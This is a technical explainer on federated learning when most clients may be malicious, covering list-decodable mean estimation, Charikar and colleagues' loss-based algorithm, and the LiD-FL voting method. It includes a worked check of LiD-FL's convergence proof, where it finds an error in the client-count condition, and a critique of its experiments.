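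According to *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, every method needs at least on the order of d/α samples, which here are client updates. Much of this requirement would remain even if the server knew which clients were honest. The average of αm honest updates is typically about σ√(d/(αm)) from the true gradient, which is within the target error of σ/√α only if m is at least d. With 500 clients, 200 of them honest, the average would be off by about 15.6σ, compared with a target of 1.6σ.

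Zhao and Wan use a robust mean estimator in every round, together with a small trusted dataset. Under additive contamination, the untrusted clients' term in the error bound is proportional to √((1 + 2d/(αm))/n). For the 62-class classifier and 500 clients, this term is 22 times what it would be with unlimited clients. Each client could make up the difference by averaging over nearly 490 times as many examples.

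They acknowledge that their theory is weak when d is much larger than m, but their experiments went better than the theory would suggest. With 500 machines, 70% of them malicious, they trained a digit classifier with 25,450 parameters, and their method clearly outperformed earlier defences that also use trusted data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that so few machines would withstand a worst-case attack. In their synthetic experiments, for instance, the malicious machines only sent random noise.

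### Clients that change their behaviour

The server might try to reduce the number of branches by remembering which clients supported each candidate. Honest clients should stay in the same group from round to round, apart from noise, but malicious clients can behave well in some rounds and attack in others. Suppose three of ten clients are honest and the other seven also follow the rules in the first round, so the server puts all ten in one group. If it keeps that group and averages within it, the seven can take over the model in the second round.

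Regrouping in every round prevents this, but the server must then work out which new group continues which old one, and malicious clients can support a different candidate each time. The server also can't just keep the clients that stay together in every round, because the original multi-filter guarantees only that some version of the data retains three quarters of the honest weight. If four rounds each lost a different quarter, no honest client would have stayed in the group for all four.

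Ignoring earlier rounds is also risky. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) study attackers that hide a small bias within the normal noise of honest gradients and push in the same direction every round, so that the bias accumulates. They prove that this can defeat any algorithm whose result stays the same if the clients' labels are shuffled separately in each round, which includes the median and Krum. On some strongly convex problems, the loss stays above its minimum by at least order (1 − α)σ²/c however long training lasts, provided there are at least 4(1 + log T) malicious clients, where T is the number of rounds (about 32 clients for 1,000 rounds).

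Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients to about a tenth but does not shrink a constant bias, which makes the bias easier to detect. This works only if the same clients are malicious throughout. They point out that if a different set can be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

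Limited switching is less harmful. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) nearly match the best known long-run convergence rate for fixed attackers, even when clients change sides in up to about √T of T training rounds, such as 100 out of 10,000. Momentum uses about √T rounds of history, so a client's past attacks affect its messages long after it has become honest. Their method uses only about log T rounds of history on average. It still requires an honest majority in every round.

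### Estimating once, pruning or grouping

The server can avoid branching by estimating only once. Each client trains a model on its own data, and the server runs a list-decodable mean estimator on the m final models. This takes one round of communication, but it still needs on the order of d/α clients, and each client must be able to learn a reasonable model alone. In linear regression, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note, a client with on the order of d samples has enough information to find the answer. The approach therefore suits clients that have little need for federated learning. With neural networks, long separate training can also produce good models whose average is useless.

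Pruning after every round keeps the list short, but the server needs a way to judge the candidates. In batch regression, the learner holds all the samples and can compare predictions. A federated server holds none, so it has to rely on the clients, most of which may be malicious. Liu and colleagues let the clients vote, so every client has to download and evaluate every candidate. Merging candidates with similar parameters would take less work, but it can miss duplicates among neural networks, because reordering the hidden units changes the parameters without changing the predictions.

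A third option is to keep groups of clients and train one model per group. The regression algorithm of Das and colleagues does this, but on a fixed dataset, where a malicious batch cannot change between steps.

Federated methods that group clients mostly address differences in the clients' data. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) sorts clients into clusters and then runs a Byzantine-tolerant optimiser inside each one. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) also trains a model for each cluster, and limits the number of malicious clients based on the worst case, in which they all attack the smallest cluster. If the optimiser needs an honest majority and the smallest cluster has 20 honest clients, 20 attackers can defeat the optimiser in that cluster, even if the network has 1,000 clients.

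In *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023), each client instead builds a group around itself. At every step it sends its current model to all the others, receives their gradients at that model, and averages the ones closest to its own. The client can use its own gradient as a reference point, which the server lacks, and regrouping at every step lets it drop a client that starts to misbehave. But with 1,000 clients, each one has to upload 999 gradients per step, which would take a phone about 87 minutes for the image classifier.

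### Handling whole loss functions

Charikar and colleagues work with each client's entire loss function, which avoids estimating gradients round by round. The server has m convex functions f₁, …, fₘ, of which αm are honest draws from one distribution. The attacker chooses the rest after seeing the honest ones. Let f̄ be the average loss over the honest distribution and w* the point that minimises it within a region of radius r around the origin.

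The theorem depends on how much the honest gradients vary. Define S by

S² = max over w and v of the honest clients' average of [v·(∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f̄(w))]²,

where w can be any point in the region and v any unit vector. This resembles bounded covariance, except that the bound has to hold at every w at once. For mean estimation, fᵢ(w) = |w − xᵢ|²/2, the deviation of the gradient is the same at every w and S is close to σ. In general, if the gradients have Gaussian-like tails and change smoothly with w, S is of order σ once there are about d honest clients, up to a logarithm. The total is again around d/α.

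Each client gets its own parameter vector wᵢ and a weight bᵢ, which starts at 1. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the vectors wᵢ and a matrix Y to minimise Σ bᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) + λ·tr(Y), subject to wᵢwᵢᵀ ⪯ Y for every client. The constraint keeps every wᵢ inside an ellipsoid described by Y, and the penalty is the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes.
2. Stop if tr(Y) is at most 6r²/α.
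3. For each client, find the average of the clients' vectors that best fits fᵢ, giving no vector a weight above 2/(αm). Let zᵢ be the increase in fᵢ when this average replaces wᵢ.
4. Multiply each bᵢ by 1 − zᵢ/z_max, where z_max is the largest zᵢ among clients that still have weight.

Each client has its own vector, so an attacker can affect the honest vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid. Without the penalty, every client would fit its own data, including the noise. In high dimensions, the noise of different clients points in nearly perpendicular directions, so an ellipsoid containing all of it would have a very large trace. A direction that many clients share adds to the trace only once. For the 62-class classifier with α = 0.4, the trace is limited to 15r², so the ellipsoid can have half-axes of length r in at most 15 perpendicular directions, compared with 48,670 for a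 ball of radius r.

A malicious client could still stretch the ellipsoid by submitting an extremely steep loss, so the algorithm reduces some clients' weights. Suppose there are 100 clients, α = 0.2 and the model has one parameter. One attacker submits the loss (w − 1,000)² and gets the parameter 1,000, while the other clients have parameters near 0. No client can contribute more than a tenth of an average of these parameters, so the permitted average closest to 1,000 is about 100, which raises the attacker's loss to about 810,000. No other client's loss rises as much, so the attacker loses all its weight. An honest client's parameter is close to many others, so some permitted average gives it almost as low a loss, and it loses almost no weight. Ten attackers with the same target would also keep almost all their weight, but they would add only one direction to the ellipsoid.

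Whenever the trace is above the limit, honest clients account for at most a fraction α/2 of the weight that step 4 removes. They start with a total weight of αm, so they never lose more than half of it. Each repetition reduces at least one more weight to zero, so the algorithm eventually stops.

### The error bound and the list

Let ŵ be the weighted average of the honest clients' final vectors. Charikar and colleagues prove that

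f̄(ŵ) − f̄(w*) ≤ 18Sr/√α.

In the proof, enlarging the ellipsoid to include w* would raise its trace by at most r². The honest vectors must therefore fit the honest losses as well as w* does, up to a total error of λr². Replacing those vectors with their average adds at most αmS(√tr(Y) + r), and replacing the honest clients' losses with f̄ adds at most 2αmSr. A smaller λ reduces the first error but allows a larger ellipsoid. With λ = √(8α)·mS/r, the three errors add up to at most 9√α·mSr. Dividing by the remaining honest weight, which is at least αm/2, gives the bound.

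The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so it cannot compute ŵ and knows only that ŵ lies in the ellipsoid. The bound can also be too weak to be useful, as Charikar and colleagues note for linear classification. For the 62-class classifier with α = 0.4, the bound is about 28Sr, while a model with all parameters at zero has a loss of only ln 62 ≈ 4.1. If S and r are both around 1, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee. Averaging over n examples per client would reduce S by a factor of about √n.

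The ellipsoid can be turned into a list only if the losses are strongly convex. Most honest clients' vectors then lie close to w*, at a squared distance of order rS/(c√α). The server can divide the vectors into clusters and run the algorithm again on each one, with a smaller radius in place of r. A fixed partition might split the honest cluster, so the algorithm tries many random partitions, each of which keeps that cluster whole with probability 7/8. For each client, it then looks for a new vector on which at least half of the runs roughly agree. Each client has at most one current vector, so there are never more candidates than clients.

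The radius halves at each stage until it is near the final error. The server then picks well-separated centres, each with at least (1 − ε)αm vectors nearby, for some ε up to 1/2. The list of centres has at most 1/((1 − ε)α) entries, which means at most five for α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. For fixed ε, one of these centres is within order (S/c)·√(log(2/α)/α) of w*, a bound that no longer depends on r.

### Running it over a network

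The algorithm needs the value and gradient of each fᵢ at many points, so it has the same problem as batch regression. Unless clients upload their data, the server has to query them at every step, and the theorem doesn't cover a malicious client whose answers aren't consistent with any convex function.

The algorithm also needs a very large amount of memory and computation. For the 62-class classifier, Y has about 2.4 billion entries and takes 9.5 GB at four bytes each. For the image classifier with 1.3 million parameters, it would take nearly 7 TB. Step 1 is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that takes a lot of computation to solve at this scale, with a separate matrix constraint for every client. With 121,675 clients and α = 0.4, the algorithm might have to solve it as many as 97,340 times. Producing the list takes far more computation, because for a 1% chance of failure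 the first clustering stage uses about 593 random partitions, and the server runs the whole algorithm on every piece of each one.

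## How does LiD-FL carry a list of models through training?

LiD-FL keeps its list short by removing one model in every round. The server has no data to test the models on, so the clients vote. Attackers may cast most of the votes and can keep some of their own models on the list. But a good model stays on the list unless it comes last, and a minority of honest clients can prevent that if the list is long enough.

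### One round

The server starts with a list of L models and repeats these steps for T rounds:

1. Draw one model w from the list and one of the m clients, both uniformly at random.
2. Send w to that client. An honest client runs some steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data and returns its update u. A malicious client returns any vector it likes.
3. Add w + u to the list and keep w as well, which makes L + 1 models.
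4. Send all L + 1 models to every client and collect one vote from each. An honest client computes each model's loss on its validation data, which it has kept out of training, and votes for the model with the lowest loss. A malicious client votes as it likes.
5. Remove the model with the fewest votes.

Liu and colleagues use a single client's update because no robust aggregator is reliable when most updates are malicious, whereas a client drawn at random is honest with probability α. (They also tried combining the updates of many clients.)

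Suppose four of ten clients are honest and L = 2. The list contains a useful model A, with a loss of 0.50, and a poisoned model B, with a loss of 4. The server draws A and an honest client, which trains A to produce A′, with a loss of 0.48. The four honest clients vote for A′. If the six malicious clients vote for B, the server drops A, which has no votes, and keeps A′ and B.

In the next round, the server draws A′ and a malicious client, whose update produces C, a model with a loss of 9. The honest clients vote for A′ again. The attackers can give B and C three votes each, but A′ has four, so either B or C drops out. A′ is unchanged because the server added C to the list without overwriting A′.

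This way, LiD-FL avoids the branching that makes repeated mean estimation take so much computation. With L = 5, the server never has more than six models, and a wrong choice usually wastes only one round.

### Why a good model survives the vote

A model with more than m/(L + 1) votes cannot come last. If it did, each of the L + 1 models would have more than m/(L + 1) votes, and the total would exceed m, but there are only m votes. The same reasoning rules out a tie for last place. (Elections by single transferable vote use this threshold too, under the name of the Droop quota.)

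If all αm honest clients vote for the same model, that model is therefore safe whenever αm > m/(L + 1), which is equivalent to L > 1/α − 1. The smallest whole number L that satisfies this is ⌊1/α⌋, so the server needs two models when α = 0.4 and five when α = 0.2. When α is above one half, one model is enough, and each round is a majority vote between the current model and its proposed replacement.

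A shorter list can fail. Suppose 7 of 35 clients are honest, so that α = 0.2, and the server keeps four models. In a vote among five models, if the honest clients all vote for the same one, the 28 attackers can give seven votes to each of the other four, so that all five tie for last. With L = 5, the vote is among six models, and the attackers would need 35 votes to force the same tie.

The server therefore needs a lower bound on α. If the bound is set at 0.4 and the server keeps two models, but only 30% of clients are honest, the attackers can give two poisoned models 35% of the votes each. The good model gets only 30% and is dropped from the list, and the attackers can use the same majority to remove any later improvement. If the bound is set too low, the list is longer than necessary and training is slower, but the voting argument still holds.

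The server cannot tell from vote counts which model is good. With 35 clients and L = 5, the attackers can keep four poisoned models on the list indefinitely by giving each of them seven votes, as many as the good model gets. If 14 of the 35 clients are honest and L = 2, the attackers can give a poisoned model 21 votes, while the good one gets 14.

### When honest clients disagree

Honest clients have different validation data, so they may disagree about which of two similar models is better. In the ten-client example, suppose one of the four honest clients prefers A (loss 0.50) to A′ (loss 0.48). A′ then has three honest votes and A has one. The attackers can give three votes to A and three to B, which leaves A with four votes and A′ and B tied for last with three each. The server might remove A′, but A stays on the list, so the attackers have undone only a 0.02 improvement in loss.

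Suppose each honest client estimates every model's loss to within η. If the best model's true loss is more than 2η below all the others, every honest client will also estimate its loss as the lowest and vote for it, so it survives. If another model's loss is within 2η of the best model's, honest votes may split and the attackers may be able to remove the best model. But the server removes only one model per round, so the other one remains. In both cases, the vote raises the lowest loss on the list by at most 2η.

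It doesn't matter who trained the surviving model. If a malicious client contributes the model with the lowest loss, honest clients vote for it and the rest of the argument still applies.

### The convergence theorem

Let f(w) be the average loss of model w over the honest clients' training data, and let w* be its minimiser. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss of one model on the list approaches that of w*, under several assumptions. All honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and hold equal amounts. The loss on every example is strongly convex with constant c and smooth with constant β, meaning that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. The client the server draws takes only one gradient step, of size 1/β. The noise in that client's gradient averages to zero and has variance at most V. For the proof to work, V must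 bound the total variance over all d parameters, whereas σ² in the bounded-covariance assumption bounds the variance in each direction separately.

The remaining assumption is that, for any model w, each client can estimate f(w) to within η with probability at least p, independently of the other clients. Liu and colleagues call a procedure that does this an (η, p)-accurate validation oracle.

If L is at least ⌊1/α⌋ and there are enough clients, then with probability at least 1 − δT the final list contains a model w_T with

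E[f(w_T) − f(w*)] ≤ exp(−cα(1 − δ)T/(βL)) · E[f(w₀) − f(w*)] + ε,

where w₀ is the starting model, δ bounds the chance that the vote fails in any one round, and

ε = L(4ηβ + V)/(2cα(1 − δ)).

(The published formula for ε multiplies by 1 − δ, but the proof requires dividing by it. Since δ is tiny, the two are almost equal.)

The theorem needs identically distributed data mainly because of the vote. Each client judges every model on its own data, so its vote is useful to the others only if their data are similar. The strong convexity assumption excludes neural networks, as well as logistic regression unless the loss penalizes large parameters.

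As an example of a validation oracle, Liu and colleagues suggest averaging the loss over fresh samples from the same distribution. If no loss exceeds H, their formula gives a sample size of 2H²·ln(2/(1 − p))/η². With H = 1 and p = 0.99, a client needs about 4,200 samples for η = 0.05, while 200 samples give η ≈ 0.23. The honest clients' training data must include at least as many samples, so that f is close to the average loss over the population.

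This example doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A strongly convex loss grows without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum, so no fixed H covers every vector a malicious client could send. That is probably harmless, because a client doesn't need an accurate loss for an obviously bad model. More seriously, the formula applies only to models chosen independently of the validation data. If a client uses one validation set throughout training, its votes influence which models survive, so later models depend on that set. An attacker who knew the honest clients' validation data could also design a model that scores well on those samples and badly elsewhere. The theorem avoids both difficulties by assuming that the oracle is accurate for any model.

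### Good rounds and bad rounds

In the proof, a round is good if the server draws both the best model on the list and an honest client. The server draws the best model with probability at least 1/L and an honest client with probability α, so a round is good with probability at least α/L. With α = 0.4 and L = 2, this bound is one round in five, or about 300 of 1,500. With α = 0.2 and L = 5, it is one in 25, or about 60.

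In a good round, the best model takes an ordinary step of stochastic gradient descent. The server picks the client at random, so the expected gradient is the gradient of f. Because f is smooth, a step of size 1/β lowers the expected loss by at least |∇f(w)|²/(2β) − V/(2β), where the second term accounts for the noise. Because f is strongly convex, |∇f(w)|² is at least 2c times the excess loss, f(w) − f(w*). The step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − c/β and adds at most V/(2β). The vote can then raise the excess loss by at most 2η.

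In every other round, the best model from the previous round is still among the candidates, so the excess rises by at most 2η. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases and allow V/(2β) for noise in both. If xₜ is the expected excess of the best model after round t, then, leaving out the small correction for δ,

xₜ ≤ (1 − cα/(βL))·xₜ₋₁ + 2η + V/(2β).

Applying this inequality T times produces the exponential in the theorem, and the terms added in each round sum to ε.

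Suppose β/c = 10, so that each good round removes a tenth of the excess. After 1,500 rounds, the exponential factor is e⁻³⁰ for α = 0.4, which is negligible, and e⁻⁶, or about 1/400, for α = 0.2. For a harder problem with β/c = 100, the factor is 5% for α = 0.4 and 55% for α = 0.2, so more than half of the initial excess may remain in the second case.

Since L is about 1/α, the chance of a good round is about α², so halving the honest fraction roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. Attackers can slow progress to this rate by filling the other L − 1 places with poisoned models. Otherwise, several places may hold models almost as good as the best, and a larger share of rounds will be useful.

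### The error that remains

The excess stops shrinking once the average gain per round is no larger than the amount the vote can undo. If the gradients have no noise, this happens when the excess is 2ηβL/(cα). With β/c = 10 and η = 0.01, this value is 1.0 for α = 0.4 and L = 2, and 5 for α = 0.2 and L = 5. The 62-class classifier has a loss of about 4.1 when all its parameters are zero, so a guarantee of being within 5 of the minimum would be worthless there. Even η = 0.01 would require about 106,000 validation samples per client with H = 1 and p = 0.99.

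Training will probably do much better than this bound. A client tests all the models on the same samples, so its errors in estimating the losses of two similar models largely cancel, and it can compare the models more accurately than it can estimate either loss. The proof doesn't use this, and allows the vote to add 2η to the loss in every round, including long runs of bad rounds.

The proof also includes gradient noise from every round, though the best model takes a gradient step only in good rounds. Counting the noise only in good rounds reduces its contribution to ε from LV/(2cα) to V/(2c). The reduced term is 5 times smaller for α = 0.4 with L = 2, and 25 times smaller for α = 0.2 with L = 5.

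V can still be large because it includes the noise in every parameter. If the variance is σ² in each direction, V is dσ², which is 48,670σ² for the 62-class classifier. The best error for list-decodable mean estimation doesn't depend on d. The difference is partly because LiD-FL uses one client's gradient at a time, without averaging the noise over clients. The client can reduce V by averaging over more examples. A smaller step size would also help, but it would slow progress.

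### How many clients the vote needs

The theorem requires enough clients for the vote to be reliable. An honest client is sure to recognise a clearly best model if it estimates all L + 1 losses accurately, which has a probability of at least p^(L+1) if the errors are independent. The vote can fail only if at most m/(L + 1) of the αm honest clients vote for that model. So the expected share of honest clients that vote correctly exceeds the necessary share by at least

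g = p^(L+1) − 1/((L + 1)α).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent quantities falls far below its expected value. Here it bounds the chance of failure by exp(−2αm·g²). In the proof, Liu and colleagues then replace g² with g. Since g is less than 1, g² is smaller than g, so their bound is lower than Hoeffding's inequality justifies. The published theorem therefore requires

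m ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2αg),

while the correct condition has g² in place of g.

With α = 0.4, L = 2, p = 0.99 and an allowed total failure chance of 5% over 1,500 rounds, δ = 0.05/1,500, or 1 in 30,000, and ln(1/δ) ≈ 10.3. An honest client votes correctly with probability 0.970, and the model is safe if more than 0.833 of the honest clients vote correctly, so g ≈ 0.137. The published condition requires 95 clients, and the corrected one requires 687.

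The version that Liu and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025 has the same error but corrects some others. In the preprint, the proof's condition on the number of honest clients has ln δ, which is negative, instead of ln(1/δ), and lacks a factor of 2. The proof also leaves out the gradient noise that appears in the theorem, and the conference version restores it.

The rest of the proof needs only a failure chance of at most δ per round, so the theorem still holds with the larger number of clients. However, Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of failure. Calculating directly with the binomial distribution shows that the total chance of failure could be as high as 17% with 95 clients, 38 of them honest, but is at most about 2% with 125 clients, 50 of them honest. The published figure is therefore too low, but the number of clients needed in this example is much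 closer to it than to 687.

A longer list makes the vote more reliable because each model needs a smaller share of the votes to be safe. The table uses the same p and the same total failure chance.

| α | L | Expected good rounds in 1,500, at least | Clients, published condition | Clients, corrected condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 300 | 95 | 687 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 200 | 39 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 60 | 239 | 2,204 |
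| 0.2 | 6 | 50 | 119 | 544 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 59 | 133 |

At α = 0.4, adding a third model to the list reduces the number of clients required by a factor of six but also reduces the guaranteed number of good rounds by a third. The bound on the remaining error also grows with L.

The extra place matters most when α is just above 1/(L + 1). For α = 0.35, ⌊1/α⌋ is 2, and the corrected condition requires about 46,000 clients with two models but only 243 with three. If p were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the two-model list would have no guarantee, because too few honest clients would be sure to vote correctly. The minimum L = ⌊1/α⌋ is therefore enough only if p^(L+1) is greater than 1/((L + 1)α).

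The requirement grows slowly with the length of training, rising from 687 to about 840 for ten times as many rounds. It depends much more on honest clients making independent mistakes. Liu and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to dependent estimates, but if all honest clients tend to misjudge the same model at once, adding more clients won't help.

If a vote fails, all the remaining models may be poisoned. The theorem therefore covers only training runs in which no vote fails.

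### Sampling and voting in place of statistics

List-decodable mean estimators find candidates by examining how the updates are spread out. A LiD-FL server can't do this because it receives only one update per round, which it applies without testing. It relies on drawing honest clients often enough, and on the vote to preserve the progress they make.

The number of clients therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. For the 62-class classifier at α = 0.4, mean estimation needs on the order of 121,675 clients per round, while the corrected voting condition requires 687 with two models. The variance bound in LiD-FL only limits how much noise an honest training step adds, whereas in mean estimation it limits how far fakes can move a candidate without being conspicuous.

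A statistical filter may miss a malicious update whose small bias is hidden within the normal noise of honest gradients, but honest clients can vote against the update if it noticeably raises the validation loss. Conversely, an update that looks nothing like the others can survive the vote if it lowers the loss. The vote cannot detect harm that leaves the validation loss unchanged, such as a hidden backdoor.

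The list is still necessary because the votes are as untrustworthy as the updates. With α = 0.2, four groups of attackers could each train and vote as if their own made-up data were real. A list of five has room for their four models and an honest one.

In a later paper with the same title as Zhao and Wan's, Wenyu Liu, Tianqiang Huang and colleagues (2026) also allow a malicious majority, but they do use the statistics of the updates. Their server calculates the covariance of all the updates it receives and removes those that increase it most. It then averages the remaining updates in most directions, but relies on a small trusted dataset in the directions where the updates vary most (more than 20 directions at α = 0.4). This produces one gradient and therefore one model. A LiD-FL server has no trusted data of its own and depends on the honest clients' validation data, without knowing which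 clients are honest.

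## How well does LiD-FL work in experiments?

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL in simulations with 35 clients, of which 14, 21 or 28 were malicious (40%, 60% or 80%). These tests show how the method behaves in settings where nobody has proved that it works. The theorem requires more than 35 clients and assumes that each takes one gradient step at a time, while the simulated clients take 20 or 25. Some of the tests also use neural networks, which the theorem excludes.

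### The setup

The FEMNIST dataset has 805,263 images of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Liu and colleagues used 5% of them to train a logistic-regression classifier and a small convolutional network (a neural network designed for images). The CIFAR-10 dataset has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, of which they used 50,000 to train only a neural network. They divided the images in each dataset among clients at random, so all clients' data came from the same distribution. FEMNIST clients had about 1,150 images each on average, with 828 for training, 207 for validation and 115 for the final test.

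Training took 1,500 rounds on FEMNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10. The list had the minimum length ⌊1/α⌋, which is one model when 40% of clients were malicious, two when 60% were and five when 80% were.

In each run, the malicious clients used one of six attacks on the updates:

- **Label flipping:** they train as instructed, but on wrongly labelled images.
- **Sign flipping:** they send the reverse of their true update.
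- **Gauss:** they send random noise with the same variance as their true update.
- **Little:** they send the honest average with a small shift, hidden within the normal variation of honest updates.
- **Empire:** they send the honest average reversed, and scaled so that the average over all clients points slightly the wrong way.
- **Omniscient:** they send whatever makes the plain average equal to a vector of their choice.

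The last three attacks require knowing the honest clients' updates. Most honest clients do no training in a LiD-FL round, so the simulated attacker knows everyone's data and computes the updates these clients would have sent.

Malicious clients also vote. In the "Worst" voting attack, they all vote for the model with the highest validation loss. In the "Random" attack, each votes for a random model other than the one with the lowest loss. The main results use the Worst attack.

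The four baselines are the plain average, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a norm-bounded mean, which limits the length of each update before averaging. Liu and colleagues roughly approximated the geometric median with a single step of an iterative algorithm. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

### Results with 60% malicious clients

The table gives the test accuracy under the most damaging of the six attacks, and under the Gauss attack alone.

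| Method | FEMNIST, logistic regression: worst | Gauss | FEMNIST, network: worst | Gauss | CIFAR-10, network: worst | Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiD-FL | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Plain average | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Geometric median | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
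| Norm-bounded mean | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

In the worst case, every baseline is about as accurate as random guessing, which would score 0.016 with 62 classes and 0.10 with ten. Excluding the Gauss attack, the highest baseline accuracy is 0.44, for the norm-bounded mean with logistic regression under the Little attack. LiD-FL's accuracy hardly depends on the attack, ranging from 0.55 to 0.57 for logistic regression, 0.71 to 0.73 for the FEMNIST network and 0.50 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10.

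For LiD-FL, Liu and colleagues tested every model in the final list on all the clients' test images and reported the highest average. This is a fair test of the list-decodable guarantee, but a server with no test data wouldn't know which model to deploy. Picking the best model after testing can't explain much of LiD-FL's lead, since the list has only two models and the worst-case gap is at least 41 percentage points.

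### Random noise

Under the Gauss attack, all four baselines beat LiD-FL on CIFAR-10 and with logistic regression. Random noise does little harm to an average because it mostly cancels out. Each noise vector is about as long as a true update, but the 21 malicious clients' vectors point in unrelated directions, so they shift the average by only about 13% of the length of one update. If the 14 honest updates roughly agree, they shift it by 40% of that length. The baselines therefore benefit from many honest clients at once, while LiD-FL uses one client's update per round and wastes the round if that client is malicious.

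With the FEMNIST network, only the norm-bounded mean did better than LiD-FL. The plain average scored 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which would fit two good runs and three collapsed ones. Evidently, noise can still ruin this network's training if the server doesn't limit the length of the updates.

Liu and colleagues report no results without attackers, so the closest available reference for undisturbed training is the best baseline under the Gauss attack. LiD-FL scores 5 to 7 points below that baseline on FEMNIST and 10 to 13 points below it on CIFAR-10. Some of this loss comes from relying on one client at a time.

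### Fewer attackers and more

The robust aggregators mostly failed when 40% of the clients were malicious, although they should still work with an honest majority. With logistic regression, the best worst-case score among the baselines was 0.24, compared with 0.57 for LiD-FL. With the FEMNIST network, the scores were 0.05 and 0.74.

The list cannot explain this lead, because LiD-FL keeps only one model at 40%. The advantage must come largely from the vote, since the baselines never evaluate a model. A defence that also used the clients' validation data but kept a single model would have been a more informative comparison at 60% and 80%. The settings may also have put the baselines at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate, momentum, batch size and number of local steps that worked best for LiD-FL without attacks, and they don't mention tuning the other methods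 separately.

With 80% malicious clients and logistic regression, LiD-FL scored between 0.49 and 0.55, only 2 to 6 points less than at 60%. The guaranteed number of good rounds falls much more, from 300 to 60, so probably many more rounds were useful than the theorem guarantees. The baselines again dropped to 0.01 in the worst case, but they again beat LiD-FL under the Gauss attack, scoring 0.53 to 0.57 against its 0.49.

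The 80% results for the FEMNIST network are less reliable. In the preprint's table, the rows for the plain average and both medians are identical to the 60% rows, including every standard deviation. Four of LiD-FL's six entries also match, and the other two are 0.68 under the Empire attack and 0.58 under the Little attack. Separate runs with seven more attackers would be unlikely to agree so closely, especially with standard deviations as large as 0.36, so this looks like a copying error. The conference version by Liu and colleagues includes only the 60% results, so it doesn't settle the matter.

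The second of these has a standard deviation of 0.26, while the other five have standard deviations of 0.03 or 0.04. Four runs at about 0.71 and one at about 0.06 would produce exactly these figures. If that happened, LiD-FL failed completely in one run out of five, which can't be seen from the average alone. The Little attack could plausibly cause such a failure because its updates make a model only slightly worse, which is hard for a client to detect with 207 validation images.

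### Wasted votes

The Worst voting attack is weaker than its name suggests. With 60% malicious clients, each vote has three candidate models, and all 21 attackers vote for the same one, so the 14 honest clients decide which of the other two stays. With 80% malicious clients, there are six candidates, and all 28 attackers again vote for the same one. Any other model with at least one honest vote is then certain to stay unless the remaining four also have honest votes.

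The Random attack can do more damage when honest clients disagree. Suppose eight of the 14 honest clients vote for the best model and six for the second best, while the 21 attackers split at random between the second best and a poisoned model. The best model then comes last about 81% of the time, whereas it always survives if all 14 honest clients vote for it.

Liu and colleagues tried the Random attack with 60% malicious clients on FEMNIST. They found that most scores changed by no more than 0.02 and concluded that Random is usually the less effective of the two. The exception is again the Little attack on the network, where accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.60. They give no standard deviation for this figure, but one collapsed run in five could explain the drop.

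Neither attack divides the votes deliberately, although a Byzantine client may do so. Suppose each honest client recognises a clearly best model with probability 0.97, as in the earlier example. At least three of the 14 would then fail to recognise it in about 0.7% of rounds, or about 11 of 1,500. In each of those rounds, attackers who coordinated their votes could remove the best model, however far ahead it was. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how LiD-FL would cope with the voting strategy that its proof has to rule out.

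The attacks on updates have a similar weakness. Empire and the omniscient attack exploit averaging, which LiD-FL doesn't do, so a malicious client that uses them just proposes a bad model for the honest clients to reject. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Its tests include an attack that searches for the largest change that will still get past the server's rule. An equivalent attack on LiD-FL would search for the most harmful model that honest clients would still vote for.

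LiD-FL does better on another of their criteria, the choice of datasets. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are unusually robust to poisoning. LiD-FL was tested on FEMNIST, which is similar to MNIST but harder, and on CIFAR-10, which is a different task.

### Longer lists

Liu and colleagues varied the list size L from 2 to 5 on FEMNIST with 60% malicious clients. They used label flipping and sign flipping with both voting attacks. Accuracy showed no clear trend as L changed, staying between 0.55 and 0.58 for logistic regression and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the network.

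This is better than we would expect from the theorem, since going from two models to five cuts the guaranteed number of good rounds from 300 to 120. But that guarantee holds even against attackers who fill every spare place with a poisoned model, which neither voting attack is designed to do.

Results also varied less between runs when the list was longer. For the network under label flipping and Worst voting, the standard deviation fell from 0.04 with two models to less than 0.01 with five. Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater stability, but some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the best of five models naturally varies less than the better of two. The researchers did not repeat the test with the Little attack, where extra stability would matter most.

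### Averaging nearby updates

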